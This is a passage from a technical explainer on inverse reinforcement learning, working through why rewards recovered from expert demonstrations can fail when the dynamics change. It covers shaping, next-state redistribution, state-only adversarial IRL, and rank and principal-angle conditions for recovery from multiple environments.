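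Re-optimising log π_E at temperature 1 returns the expert's old policy under any dynamics. With no entropy bonus, the agent copies the expert less exactly, because it also gains by moving towards states where the expert was predictable and the log-probabilities are therefore close to zero. Fu and colleagues call the advantage a "heavily entangled reward", because an action's advantage depends on what the best policy did in the training environment.

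They saw the effect in their 2018 experiments. In random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, adversarial IRL with an action-dependent reward learned a shaped advantage. When they drew new transition probabilities and trained a policy on that reward, it did only marginally better than random actions. They then tried two control tasks. In one, a point had to reach a goal in a maze where the way round the wall moved from left to right. In the other, a four-legged ant lost the use of two legs. The scores are mean true returns over five runs.

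| | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| Trained on the action-dependent learned reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL policy copied from the source | −29.9 | −58.8 |

Re-optimising the learned reward worked about as badly as copying the policy. In the maze, the agent kept heading for the path that was now blocked. The tasks are small by current standards, and neural networks rarely reach the exact optimum the derivation assumes, but the failures look like the ones it predicts.

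### Next-state redistribution

The true reward in the example does not depend on the next state. If the learner isn't given this information and allows rewards of the form R(s,a,s′), it can also fit the expert with a reward that depends on the next state and gives the wrong policy.

In the source environment, action a never leads from S to B, so the reward for that transition doesn't affect what the expert does. Adding 2 points to the true reward for going from S to B by action a gives a new reward that fits every demonstration and leaves every value and Q-value in the source unchanged. After the swap, a does lead to B. A trip through B now appears to be worth 2 − 0.9 = 1.1, against 0.9 for a trip through A, so the agent chooses a and earns −4.74. Any bonus above 1.8 would have the same effect.

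Skalse and colleagues call the general transformation S′-redistribution, where S′ stands for the next state. It covers any change to the reward that preserves its average over next states, for every state and action, under the source dynamics:

average of R̂(s,a,s′) under T_source = average of R(s,a,s′) under T_source

Transitions that are impossible in the source environment have zero weight in the average, so their rewards can be anything. Where an action has several possible outcomes, raising the reward for one and lowering it for another can also leave the average unchanged.

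*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a slippery grid that wraps around at its edges. In the source, an agent that tries to move right ends up to the right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other three directions slip in the same way. In the target, every move goes exactly where the agent intends. One reward function gives +1 for any step with a rightward component and −1 for any step with a leftward one. Another gives −1 for a step straight right and +2 for either diagonal step to the right, with the signs reversed on the left. In the source, trying to go right yields an average reward of 1 under both, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Trying to go left yields −1, and trying to go up or down yields 0. An expert's behavior in the source therefore can't reveal which of the two reward functions it has, but in the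 target the best move is right under the first and left under the second.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a soft-optimal policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and next-state redistribution. Shaping on the actual next state doesn't change the optimal policy under any dynamics with the same discount. So if a learner knows the expert's policy and temperature exactly and the reward it recovers still fails under new dynamics, the failure must come from redistribution.

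The failure in the table is one such case. Harmless shaping assigns −0.9 to going from S to B by action a, while the fitted reward assigns +0.9. That transition is impossible in the source environment, so replacing one number with the other is a redistribution. Averaging a shaped reward over next states is always a redistribution.

Real demonstrations constrain the reward even less, because they show the expert's policy only in states the expert can reach. The theorem for trajectories therefore also allows any reward in unreachable states. If the van can reach states that the hatchback could not, the learned reward in those states reflects the learning algorithm's biases and contains no information about the commuter.

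### Testing whether the data suffice

None of these ambiguities matters unless it affects what the reward is for. Skalse and colleagues turn this into a test. They treat a data source as a function f from rewards to data, so that f(R) is everything the learner would observe, given unlimited data, if R were the true reward. A use is another function g, and g(R) is what somebody wants to compute from the reward, such as an optimal policy in a particular environment. The data suffice for the use if, for every pair of rewards,

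f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

To prove that the data are sufficient, we must show that every pair of rewards that fit the data equally well gives the same answer. A single pair that gives different answers is enough to prove that the data are insufficient.

Let f(R) be the soft-optimal policy in the three-state source environment. The test passes if g(R) is the set of optimal policies in that environment, because neither shaping nor redistribution changes which policies are optimal there. The test fails if g(R) is the set of optimal policies after the swap, and the two rewards in the table are the counterexample.

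Skalse and colleagues show that the Q-function determines the reward only up to redistribution. Any policy or advantage computed from the Q-function therefore determines the reward no more precisely. Even a learner with the expert's exact Q-values in every state of the source environment could not rule out the 2-point bonus for going from S to B by action a. Better demonstrations or a better algorithm cannot fix this, because the source environment doesn't contain the necessary information.

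Other kinds of data leave different parts of the reward undetermined. Suppose a person compares two short pieces of behaviour and prefers one with a probability that depends on the difference in return, by the same exponential formula as the soft-optimal policy. If the pieces are the step from S to A by action a and the step from A back to S, then at temperature 1 the person prefers the step back to S 73% of the time under the true reward, but only 29% of the time under the fitted one. Unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the reward of every possible transition, so they remove the ambiguity due to shaping. They don't determine the rewards of impossible transitions, because nobody can show the person a step from S to B by action a. Comparing only complete trajectories that start in S is less informative, and would not distinguish the two rewards in the table, because both rewards give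 each such trajectory the same return.

Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources leaves strictly less ambiguity about the reward than either source does alone, if each resolves some ambiguity that the other doesn't. But within one environment, most of the sources they examine leave similar ambiguities.

### How small a change can cause failure

Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards may depend on the next state, even a change in dynamics much smaller than swapping two actions can do serious damage. For any true reward, any source and target dynamics, and any list of numbers L(s,a), some reward fits the expert in the source and has an average of exactly L(s,a) in the target for every state and action where the two dynamics differ.

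In the proof, the reward has to satisfy two linear equations for each state and action, one for its average under the source probabilities and one for its average under the target probabilities. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so the equations always have a solution.

Suppose that braking at a certain point stops the hatchback before the line 90% of the time and the van 89% of the time. The learner wants a reward for braking that averages +1 in the hatchback and −1 in the van. With u for the reward when the car stops in time and v for the reward when it doesn't, the equations are

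0.90u + 0.10v = 1

0.89u + 0.11v = −1

The solution is u = 21 and v = −179. A difference of one percentage point is enough to reverse the sign, but only with a penalty of 179. If the van's figure were 80%, u = 3 and v = −17 would be enough.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* strengthens the result. It measures how differently two rewards rank policies as a distance from 0 to 1. If the target environment's dynamics differ from the demonstration environment's in even one state, then for any expert policy, there are two rewards that both fit the policy but have a distance of 1 in the target environment.

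Banning any dependence on the next state removes redistribution as a separate source of ambiguity, and these theorems no longer apply. But shaping with the old dynamics built in remains, and it can cause the same failure. In the three-state example with Φ(A) = −100 and Φ(B) = 100, the fitted reward is −90 for a in S, +90 for b, +101 on leaving A and −101 on leaving B. In the source, a trip through A is worth −90 + 0.9 × 101 = 0.9 and a trip through B is worth −0.9, as before. If each action instead has the other's effect 1% of the time, the true value of choosing a falls only from 0.9 to 0.88 per trip. Under the fitted reward, the value of a falls to −0.92 and the value of b rises to +0.92, so the agent always chooses b, the wrong action.

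A 1% slip would have done no harm with the original fitted reward. That reward always favours a, so it gives the wrong policy only when the actions swap effects more than half the time. The other reward explains the expert just as perfectly, but it can give the wrong policy after a very small change in dynamics.

These worst cases show that the feasible set contains bad rewards, but not that a learning algorithm would pick one. A learner that penalises large rewards would be unlikely to choose a penalty of 179. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that the learned reward can be close to the true one with high probability if the true reward is probably simple or sparse, the algorithm prefers rewards of that kind, and the simple rewards that fit the data are close together. A preference for small or simple rewards does not guarantee this. In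 the three-state example, the fitted reward has two nonzero entries, like the true one, and its entries are slightly smaller, so such a preference would not rule it out.

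## Choosing what the reward may depend on

The fitted reward in the three-state example failed because it paid for action a itself, wherever a led. A state-only reward cannot do that. In the example it consists of three numbers, R(S), R(A) and R(B), and the expert's behaviour gives one equation:

0.9 × (R(A) − R(B)) = 1.8

Every state-only reward that fits therefore makes A worth exactly 2 more than B. After the swap, an agent trained on any of these rewards chooses b, which now leads to A, and earns the full 4.74.

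*Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) supports the restriction with a general argument that estimates of preferences over states are less sensitive to the dynamics behind the demonstrations. In practice, the restriction also lets the learner work from recordings that show only states, such as footage of the commuter's car with no data on the pedals.

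But the restriction helps only if the expert's true reward has this form, and even then the expert's choices may not be enough to identify it.

### How adversarial IRL separates reward from shaping

In the unrestricted version of adversarial IRL, the learned function f ends up equal to the expert's advantage. The advantage differs between actions, so a function of the state alone could not match it. Fu and colleagues therefore built f from two parts:

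f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is the reward that the learner will keep, and the other two terms are potential shaping with h as the potential. The discriminator has the same form as before. Training goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy in the source environment and record its transitions.
2. Adjust g and h together so that the discriminator D separates the expert's transitions from the policy's. This is ordinary logistic regression.
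3. Pay the policy f − log π for each transition, as in the unrestricted version, and improve it by reinforcement learning.
4. Repeat until D is close to one half everywhere.
5. Discard h and the policy. In the target environment, train a new policy on g alone.

This can work because, when the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward r depends only on the state, the expert's advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is the expert's soft value function. This has the same form as f, so g = r and h = V is a solution. In that solution, the h terms contain everything that depends on where actions lead, so discarding them leaves the true reward.

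### When the split is unique

There could be other solutions, and Fu and colleagues give conditions under which they all have the same g, up to a constant. (A constant is harmless in a task that never ends. If the agent can end the task early, adding a constant can change whether it wants to.)

Suppose that g and h also reproduce the expert's advantage on every possible transition. Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives

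g(s) − r(s) − h(s) + V(s) = γ × (V(s′) − h(s′))

The left side depends only on s, so V − h must have the same value in every state that can follow s. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. If all states are linked, a condition Fu and colleagues call decomposability, then V − h is the same everywhere and g can differ from r only by a constant.

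The three-state environment does not satisfy it. A and B are linked, because S can lead to either. But A and B can lead only to S, so no state has both S and something else as possible successors, and S is linked to nothing. As a result, both of these solutions fit the expert exactly:

| | S | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, g | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Its potential, h | 5.54 | 5.99 | 3.99 |
| Another reward, g | 5 | −3.5 | −5.5 |
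| Its potential, h | 10.54 | 5.99 | 3.99 |

Both pairs give the same f, the expert's advantage, on every transition. Further training cannot choose between them, because the discriminator is identical.

Consider a target environment in which a still leads to A, but b leaves the agent in S. Under the second reward, staying in S earns 5 at every step, for a return of 50, while cycling through A gives a return of 9.74. The agent therefore stays in S forever and earns a true return of 0 instead of 4.74. The true reward is state-only and the dynamics are deterministic, so the failure comes entirely from the missing links.

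The second reward is the true reward plus shaping from a potential of −5 in S and 0 elsewhere. In the source, every policy alternates between S and the other two states, so adding 5 in S and subtracting 4.5 elsewhere changes every policy's return by the same amount. In the target, the agent can collect the extra 5 repeatedly without the deduction.

More generally, in a deterministic environment the remaining ambiguity is a potential that is constant within each group of linked states. This ambiguity is harmless if every action in the target leads to the same group as it did in the source. Swapping a and b meets this condition, since both actions still lead to the group containing A and B. In a task whose state includes the time, states at different times are never linked. Any change that leaves the clock running normally still meets the condition, because each action still moves the clock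 forward by one step.

Fu and colleagues point out that self-transitions are enough to guarantee decomposability if every state can eventually reach every other. In the example, one self-transition is enough. If the expert could also wait in S, then S, A and B could all follow S. A soft-optimal expert would wait about 43% of the time with the true reward and more than 99% of the time with the second, so the two rewards would be easy to tell apart.

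### Random outcomes

The proof that adversarial IRL recovers the reward assumes deterministic dynamics, and it breaks in two ways without them.

One problem is that f depends on the outcome of an action. Suppose action a leads to A 90% of the time and to B otherwise. With g = r and h = V, f is 1.8 lower when a leads to B than when it leads to A, so after reaching B the discriminator would assign a higher probability that the learner was acting rather than the expert. But a leads to B equally often whoever takes it, so the optimal discriminator's output does not depend on the outcome. The true reward and the true value function therefore do not form an optimal discriminator.

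Fu and colleagues describe f in this case as a single-sample estimate of the advantage. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also calls the split approximate under stochastic dynamics. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* that performance suffers too. To address this, they estimate a transition model and use the average potential over possible next states instead of the potential of the observed next state. They also prove that such shaping is harmless if the average uses the dynamics that the agent faces.

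Averaging fixes the form of f, but decomposability is also too weak a condition when outcomes are random. Suppose an agent trying to leave A or B fails 10% of the time and stays where it is. Then A can lead to both S and A, so all three states are linked and decomposability holds. But the agent still has no choice in A or B. The expert's behaviour depends only on R(A) − R(B), as before, and the reward of 5, −3.5 and −5.5 still fits exactly.

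Cao and colleagues give a condition that covers both cases. If, in every state, a potential's average over next states is the same for all available actions, shaping with it turns one state-only reward into another without changing the expert's behaviour. The true reward is recoverable up to a constant exactly when only constant potentials have this property. In a deterministic environment, this condition amounts to decomposability. It is harder to satisfy when outcomes are random, because two actions can have the same average potential even when they lead to states with different potentials.

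Checking the condition requires knowing the dynamics. The check is a routine linear algebra calculation for a small simulator, but at best an educated guess for a real car.

### The 2018 transfer experiments

Fu and colleagues first tried the state-only version in their random environments with 16 states, where the true reward was 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere. This version recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on the recovered reward was optimal after they redrew the transition probabilities.

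The next experiments used the maze whose wall moves and the ant that loses the use of two legs. The table adds the state-only results to those of the methods that failed. It also includes guided cost learning, an older adversarial method whose discriminator judges whole trajectories instead of single steps. Scores are again mean true returns.

| | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
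| Adversarial IRL, state-only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Adversarial IRL, action-dependent | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Guided cost learning, state-only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| Guided cost learning, action-dependent | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL policy copied from the source | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, the state-only reward did almost as well as the true reward. On the ant, it closed only about half of the performance gap between the action-dependent reward and the true one, but it still produced a gait that the disabled ant could not have learned by copying the expert's movements. The intact ant had run sideways, while the disabled one turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs.

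The same optimiser reached 315.5 with the true reward, so the ant fell short because the learned reward was either wrong in some way that mattered or harder to optimise. The experiment does not show which of these was the cause.

Restricting the reward to depend only on state did not help guided cost learning. Fu and colleagues found that the method performed poorly even in the source environment. A state-only reward that does not fit the demonstrations is useless in any environment, so the restriction does not remove the need to fit the reward well.

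### What a state-only reward cannot express

A driver who wants to save fuel cares about how hard they press the pedal, as well as where the car is and how fast it is going. A state-only reward, which here depends only on position and speed, cannot penalize pressing the pedal hard.

A learner whose reward depends only on the state may attribute an action's effort penalty to the states instead. Suppose that choosing a in the three-state source environment carries an effort penalty of 3 points, while the rewards for leaving A and B remain +1 and −1. The Q-value of a is then −3 + 1.8 = −1.2 relative to b, so the expert chooses b 77% of the time. A state-only learner can fit this behavior perfectly by making B worth 1.33 more than A. After the swap, a leads to B, so an agent trained on the learned reward chooses a. On every trip it incurs the 3-point penalty and reaches the worse state. Its true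 return is −20.5, while the best policy's is still 4.74.

In other environments, no state-only reward fits. If S had two actions that both led to A, every state-only reward would make them equally likely, so an expert's strong preference for the easier one would show that the restriction was wrong. Cao and colleagues give a system of equations that has a solution exactly when some state-only reward explains the expert's policy. This check can rule out a state-only reward but can't confirm that the true reward is state-only, since the effort example also passes.

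Fu and colleagues also claim that any reward that gives the right policy under all dynamics must be state-only, but their proof assumes that the true reward is state-only. The theorem omits this assumption and is false as stated. If the commuter cares about fuel, the true reward depends on the pedals and gives the right policy in every car.

Even with that assumption, the claim is too broad, because it covers rewards that take the next state as an input. A state-only reward with potential shaping added, computed from the actual next state, depends on the next state and still produces the right policy under all dynamics. A narrower claim holds: if the true reward is state-only, then any reward R(s,a) that works under all dynamics is state-only too. Under dynamics where every action in a state leads to the same next state, the true reward makes the agent indifferent between the actions, so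 R cannot favour one of them.

A reward can transfer to new dynamics even if it depends on actions as well as states. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that such a reward generalises if the learner recovers it up to a constant, but that recovering it only up to potential shaping is not enough. It is difficult to recover a reward that precisely from demonstrations in one environment.

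Prior knowledge of the action costs can supply some of the missing information. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggest restricting the reward to a weighted sum of chosen features, which can make it easier to identify. In the effort example, a designer who knows that action a costs 3 points can build this into the reward and learn only the rest. If y is how much better leaving A is than leaving B, the expert's behaviour gives −3 + 0.9y = −1.2, so y = 2, which is correct. Where fuel use is measurable and its price to the expert is roughly known, including that cost in the reward seems better than assuming the expert doesn't care about fuel.

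### Two re-analyses from 2024

In later experiments, rewards learned by adversarial IRL often transferred badly, even when they depended only on the state. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) traced this to the reinforcement learning algorithm inside the training loop. Several earlier comparisons had used soft actor-critic, which reuses old data and gives the policy an entropy bonus. The paper recommends using proximal policy optimisation, which learns only from fresh data, in the source environment and saving soft actor-critic for re-optimisation in the target environment.

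They tested this on five transfers, with five random seeds each. Three transfers used mazes with different walls, one used the disabled ant, and one used an ant with legs twice as long. Their combination performed nearly as well as training on the true reward in all five, while rewards learned with soft actor-critic in the source environment did poorly. The result also held for rewards saved at several points late in training. This suggests that part of the 2018 shortfall on the ant came from optimisation, though the setups differ in other ways.

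Their explanation is less convincing than the result. They prove that soft actor-critic leaves an extra term in the learned reward,

γα × (average of log π(a′|s′) over next states and actions)

where α is the weight on the entropy bonus and π is the expert's policy. Because this term depends on the source policy, it need not suit a new environment. But the theorem assumes an expert who maximises reward with no entropy bonus, while the learner has one. If the expert is soft-optimal at the same temperature, the same derivation gives no extra term. And if the expert always takes a single best action, the logarithm is log 1 = 0. The term may therefore reflect a mismatch between the expert and the model of the expert more than a defect of the algorithm.

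Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recommend the same combination of algorithms for a different reason. They argue that learning from old data requires reweighting it by how likely the current policy is to take each recorded action, which adds variance that disturbs the reward. However, standard soft actor-critic does not compute these weights. Experiments give the practical advice reasonable support, but why it works is still an open question.

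Both papers also replace decomposability with a condition on a matrix P, which gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state when the expert is acting. With |S| for the number of states and I for the identity matrix, the condition is

rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

This holds exactly when the expert's policy has a single group of states that it eventually settles into and keeps revisiting. The three-state environment satisfies this condition, since P − I has rank 2, but the reward of 5, −3.5 and −5.5 still fits the expert and fails in the target. Letting the discount approach 1, as both papers do, doesn't help, because the reward shaped with a potential of −5 in S fits the expert at every discount. The proof is wrong because it solves for potentials that leave the reward unchanged, which excludes the harmful ones that change the reward without changing the behaviour.

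Zhang, Liu and colleagues give a counterexample to decomposability. In it, a middle state leads to itself and to two outer states with probability one third each, and the agent never leaves an outer state. All three states are linked, but P − I has rank 1. P is the same whether the middle state has three actions, each leading to one state for certain, or one action with three random outcomes. With three actions, the original proof applies and the reward is recoverable. With one action, the expert never makes a choice, so its behaviour reveals nothing about the reward. Therefore, no condition on P alone can determine whether the reward is recoverable.

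Zhang, Zhou and Zhou study how often the rank condition holds when the dynamics are unknown. They draw each row of P at random and prove that, as the number of states grows, P − I has exactly one singular value equal to 0 while the others approach 1. The condition therefore holds with high probability, and simulations with 900 and 2,500 states support this result. Their conclusion that random environments usually allow recovery is probably right, even though the condition is faulty. With two or more actions, randomly drawn dynamics almost always satisfy the condition of Cao and colleagues as well, which is consistent with Fu and colleagues' success in random environments.

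Real environments are not random in this way. In the basic model, any state can lead to any other in one step, as if a car could jump from the motorway to the driveway. The proof allows for a limited number of barriers, and in simulated mazes the singular values moved away from 1 as the barriers grew wider. Roads, turn-taking and mechanical cycles impose far more structure than a limited number of barriers does, and this kind of structure is why the three-state example fails.

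### Learning what to leave out

A learner can let the reward depend on actions but try to remove the information about where they lead. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) do this in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, and call the state-only assumption too strict. One network encodes the state, another encodes the action, and the discriminator receives only the two codes. A further network is trained to predict the next state from the codes, while the encoders are trained to make its predictions fail. The final reward averages discriminators saved throughout training, because the last one tends to have lost the ability to evaluate poor policies.

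They learned rewards for four simulated robots and re-optimised them under 20 randomly drawn strengths of gravity. They measured how often each learned reward matched the true reward in classifying a policy update as an improvement or not. Rewards from their method matched at least 91% of the time on every robot. Rewards from state-only adversarial IRL matched between 29% and 61% of the time, which is no better than guessing on average. Policies trained on rewards from their method also performed nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward.

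The method is not guaranteed to recover the true reward, and its results depend heavily on how strongly the encoders suppress information about the next state. With no suppression, the cheetah robot learned well in the source environment but not at all in the target. With too much, the codes lost information that the reward depends on. There may be no setting that avoids both problems, because the effort or fuel an action uses is often correlated with its effects. Pressing the accelerator harder uses more fuel and moves the car further, so a code that hides how far the car will go also hides much of the fuel use. In the three-state example, the action in S completely determines the next state, so removing all information about the next state would also remove the action and any effort it takes.

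Demonstrations from several environments can help a learner choose what the reward should depend on. In *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, Gui and Doshi (2025) train a network to compress states into a representation shared by several source tasks, and define the reward on that representation. In *ConTraIRL*, Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026) extend the idea to cases where both the dynamics and the goal change. For example, the sources might include an ant with one set of working legs that runs backwards and an ant with another set that runs forwards, and the target might be an ant with the first set of working legs that has to run forwards.

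ConTraIRL has one encoder for dynamics and another for goals. The dynamics encoder learns to give similar codes to expert states from the same dynamics and the same stage of the task, even if the goals differ. The goal encoder does the same with the roles of dynamics and goals swapped. The reward for a state is its similarity to the expert's average code for the target's dynamics, plus its similarity to the expert's average code for the target's goal.

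On four simulated robots, the method earned between 93% and 97% of the expert's return in unseen combinations of goals and dynamics, against 50% to 57% for Gui and Doshi's earlier method. Replacing the two encoders with one reduced the ant's score from 93% to 27%. The method did not fully separate goals from dynamics, since a simple classifier could guess the goal from the dynamics code 44% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When only the dynamics changed, the two methods performed about equally well.

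ConTraIRL also needs training data labelled with the dynamics, the goal and the stage of the task, and in the main experiments it received 20% of the states from one expert trajectory in the target environment. On the cheetah, cutting that share to 10% lowered the return from 95% to 53% of the expert's, and with no target states it fell to 4%. Gui and colleagues say that transfer without target data is outside the scope of their work. The learner also trains in the target environment while learning the reward. The results are good evidence that the method can adapt to a known target given a small amount of expert data from it, but they do not test whether a finished reward would work in an environment that was not used in training.

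## Choosing the environments in which the expert demonstrates

Restricting the form of the reward requires an assumption about what the expert cares about. A learner that can watch the same expert under several different dynamics may not need that assumption, because each environment leaves a different part of the reward undetermined.

### Three environments for three states

In the three-state example, x is how much more reward action a gives than b in S, and y is how much more leaving A gives than leaving B. The original environment reveals only that x + 0.9y = 1.8. In the swapped environment, the same expert chooses a only 14.2% of the time, which gives a second equation:

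x − 0.9y = −1.8

Adding the two equations gives 2x = 0, so x = 0 and y = 2, as under the true reward. The fitted reward that failed earlier satisfies the first equation, but it predicts that the expert will choose *a* 85.8% of the time in the swapped environment. A brief check of the demonstrations there would show that this is wrong.

Changing the expert's discount can also give a second equation. If the expert cared less about the future and used a discount of 0.5 in the original environment, its choices would show that x + 0.5y = 1. Together with the first equation, this again gives x = 0 and y = 2.

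The reward consists of four numbers, and adding a constant to all of them doesn't affect any decision, so the learner has three unknowns to find. The expert has a choice only in S, so each environment supplies one equation. Two environments therefore leave the level of S relative to A and B undetermined. The reward from the previous section with 5 in S, −3.5 in A and −5.5 in B has x = 0 and y = 2, so it fits the expert in both environments. More environments of the same kind would not help, because the agent alternates between S and the other two states whatever it does. More generally, as Cao and colleagues describe, if the states form groups that the agent visits in a fixed cycle, one can raise the rewards in one group and lower them in the next without affecting any decision.

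A third environment can fix the level of S if it lets the agent remain there. Suppose that a leads to A as before, but b leaves the agent in S. An expert with the true reward chooses a about 55% of the time, while an expert with the other reward stays in S more than 99.9% of the time. With d for the log-odds of choosing a over b, the soft-optimal formulas give

R(A) − R(S) = d/0.9 + log(1 + eᵈ)

The observed log-odds are 0.188, so A is worth 0.21 + 0.79 = 1 more than S. The learner now has the whole reward up to a constant.

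The third environment is needed if the agent can stay in S in the target environment. If every action in S still leads to A or B there, whatever the probabilities, the best choice depends only on x and y, so two environments are enough.

### When two environments are enough

The general argument works in the same way. Cao and colleagues show that every reward that fits a soft-optimal policy π has the form

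R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ × (average of V(s′) under T)

where V can be any function of the state. The demonstrations reveal π, so V is the only unknown. If the same expert demonstrates in two environments, the learner can write the reward in two ways, with unknown functions V₁ and V₂, and set the two expressions equal. This gives one linear equation for every state and action. With |S| states, there are 2|S| unknowns, so a few actions per state usually supply enough equations. Cao and colleagues prove that if the two environments differ enough for these equations to determine V₁ up to a constant, they determine the reward up to a constant too. The environments may differ in their dynamics, their discounts or both.

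*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* turns this into a condition that a computer can check. For each action, write T₁ and T₂ for the matrices of transition probabilities in the two environments, and put I − γ₁T₁ and I − γ₂T₂ side by side. Stacking these blocks for all the actions gives one large matrix, and the reward is recoverable up to a constant exactly when

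rank = 2|S| − 1

The matrix for the original and swapped three-state environments has rank 4, one short of the required 5, which leaves the level of S undetermined. The corresponding matrix for all three environments has the required rank of 8.

The condition seems easy to satisfy when nothing constrains the dynamics. The paper drew 100 random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was the required 35 every time. In a grid with 100 cells, raising the chance that the agent slipped to a random neighbouring cell from 20% to 40% was enough. The paper also shows that two experts with different discounts in one environment determine an action-dependent reward if and only if a single expert would have determined a state-only one. So a learner that would have succeeded by assuming a state-only reward can drop the assumption if it finds a second expert with the same reward and a different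 discount. It would have to know both discounts, which are hard to know for human experts.

A learner can't recover some parts of a reward, however many environments it tries. A commuter who enjoys sunshine gets the same amount of it however they drive, so no demonstration in any car can reveal that they enjoy it. The paper proves that whenever part of the state evolves independently of everything else, including the agent's actions, no number of experts can determine the full reward. But the van's driver can't control the weather either, so an error in the reward for sunshine does no harm.

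It therefore makes sense to aim for less than full recovery of the reward. Under the paper's condition for a single target, demonstrations in two environments are enough to learn an optimal policy for a third if and only if watching the expert in the third would add no information about the reward. One test used a grid with 400 states, where the agent could observe but not influence a random wind that blew it off course. After four experts had demonstrated under different wind distributions, further experts added no information about the reward. The learned reward still differed from the true one, but a policy trained on it was optimal under winds that no expert had faced. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, the rank was 552, below the 799 needed for full recovery, yet demonstrations at two levels of market volatility were enough for a third.

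### What goes wrong with finite data

The rank condition assumes that the learner knows the expert's policies exactly. With finite data, two environments can satisfy every such condition and still be almost useless for recovering the reward.

Suppose the second three-state environment is the original with a small fault, so that each action has the other's effect 1% of the time. The expert's choices then satisfy x + 0.882y = 1.764. Together with the first equation, this still gives exactly x = 0 and y = 2. But the learner has to estimate the 1.764 from how often the expert chooses a, and the true frequency is 85.4%. If the observed frequency is 86.0%, the estimate is 1.815, which gives x = 2.56 and y = −0.85. The estimated reward then makes B better than A, and an agent trained on it makes the wrong choice in the swapped environment. An error of 0.6 percentage points is typical even after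 3,000 observed choices.

The same error has almost no effect if the expert demonstrates in the fully swapped environment. The learner observes *a* chosen 14.8% of the time instead of 14.2%, and estimates *x* = 0.02 and *y* = 1.97.

Cao and colleagues note that the stability of their result depends on how well conditioned the linear system is, meaning how much it magnifies errors in the data. Errors in the estimated dynamics can also make a matrix pass the rank test by accident. According to the paper that introduced the test, a pass is reliable only if the matrix's second-smallest singular value exceeds a threshold proportional to the estimation error.

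Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) give a more extreme example, in which the learner gets the reward exactly backwards. The environment has two states, a bad one worth 0 per step and a good one worth 1, with two actions in each. The discount factor is 0.9 and the expert's temperature is 1.

- In the first environment, the next state is bad with probability 0.75, whatever the agent does.
- In the second, the next state is bad with probability 0.25, except that one of the actions in the bad state raises this by a small amount β.

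Suppose the learner returns the true reward multiplied by −1. In the first environment, actions have no effect, so the expert chooses at random, as would an expert with the negated reward. In the second, actions have almost no effect. If β is 0.05, the expert avoids the harmful action about 51% of the time, compared with about 49% under the negated reward. The negated reward fits the demonstrations in both environments almost perfectly, even though the rank condition holds for every β above zero.

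In the third environment, the good state is permanent, and an agent in the bad state can choose between staying and moving to the good one. An agent with the true reward moves 79% of the time at each step. An agent with the negated reward moves only 4% of the time. If it starts in the bad state, it loses about 9.6 in true return, including the entropy bonus. If it starts in the good state, it loses nothing, and the average is the 4.81 that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report. (The formula printed in their paper puts the choice in the good state instead. That environment would give a loss of about 1.1, so the formula probably contains a misprint.)

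The actions do almost nothing in either of the first two environments, so the second adds almost no information about the reward, even though one leads to the bad state three times as often as the other. For the commuter, driving the hatchback empty and then with a heavy trailer might be more informative than driving it in light traffic and then in heavy traffic, because the trailer changes what the brake does.

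### Principal angles

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use principal angles to measure how much a second environment adds. In the three-state example, with x and y as the axes of a graph, the expert's behaviour in each environment restricts the reward to a line, and the principal angle is the angle at which two of these lines cross. The lines for the original and swapped environments cross at 84°, so moving either slightly barely moves the crossing point. The lines for the original environment and the one with the 1% fault are nearly parallel, crossing at 0.6°, so a slight shift moves the crossing point a long way.

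With more states, the reward changes that don't alter the expert's behaviour in an environment form a subspace, a higher-dimensional version of a line. The first principal angle between two environments' subspaces is the smallest angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only directions perpendicular to those already chosen.

The first angle is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the expert's behavior in either environment. The second is zero exactly when the environments share some other ambiguity, which is when the rank condition fails. The second angle therefore measures how far two environments are from failing the rank condition.

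Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove two bounds. The first concerns a learned reward under which two experts, each in its own environment, fall short of the best possible return by at most ε̂. This reward is then ε-transferable to every possible dynamics, with

ε = ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2))

where θ₂ is the second principal angle between the two environments. The constants η and σ depend on the expert's temperature, the discount, the size of the rewards and how often the agent visits each state. Reducing θ₂ from 84° to 0.6° makes this bound roughly 18,000 times weaker.

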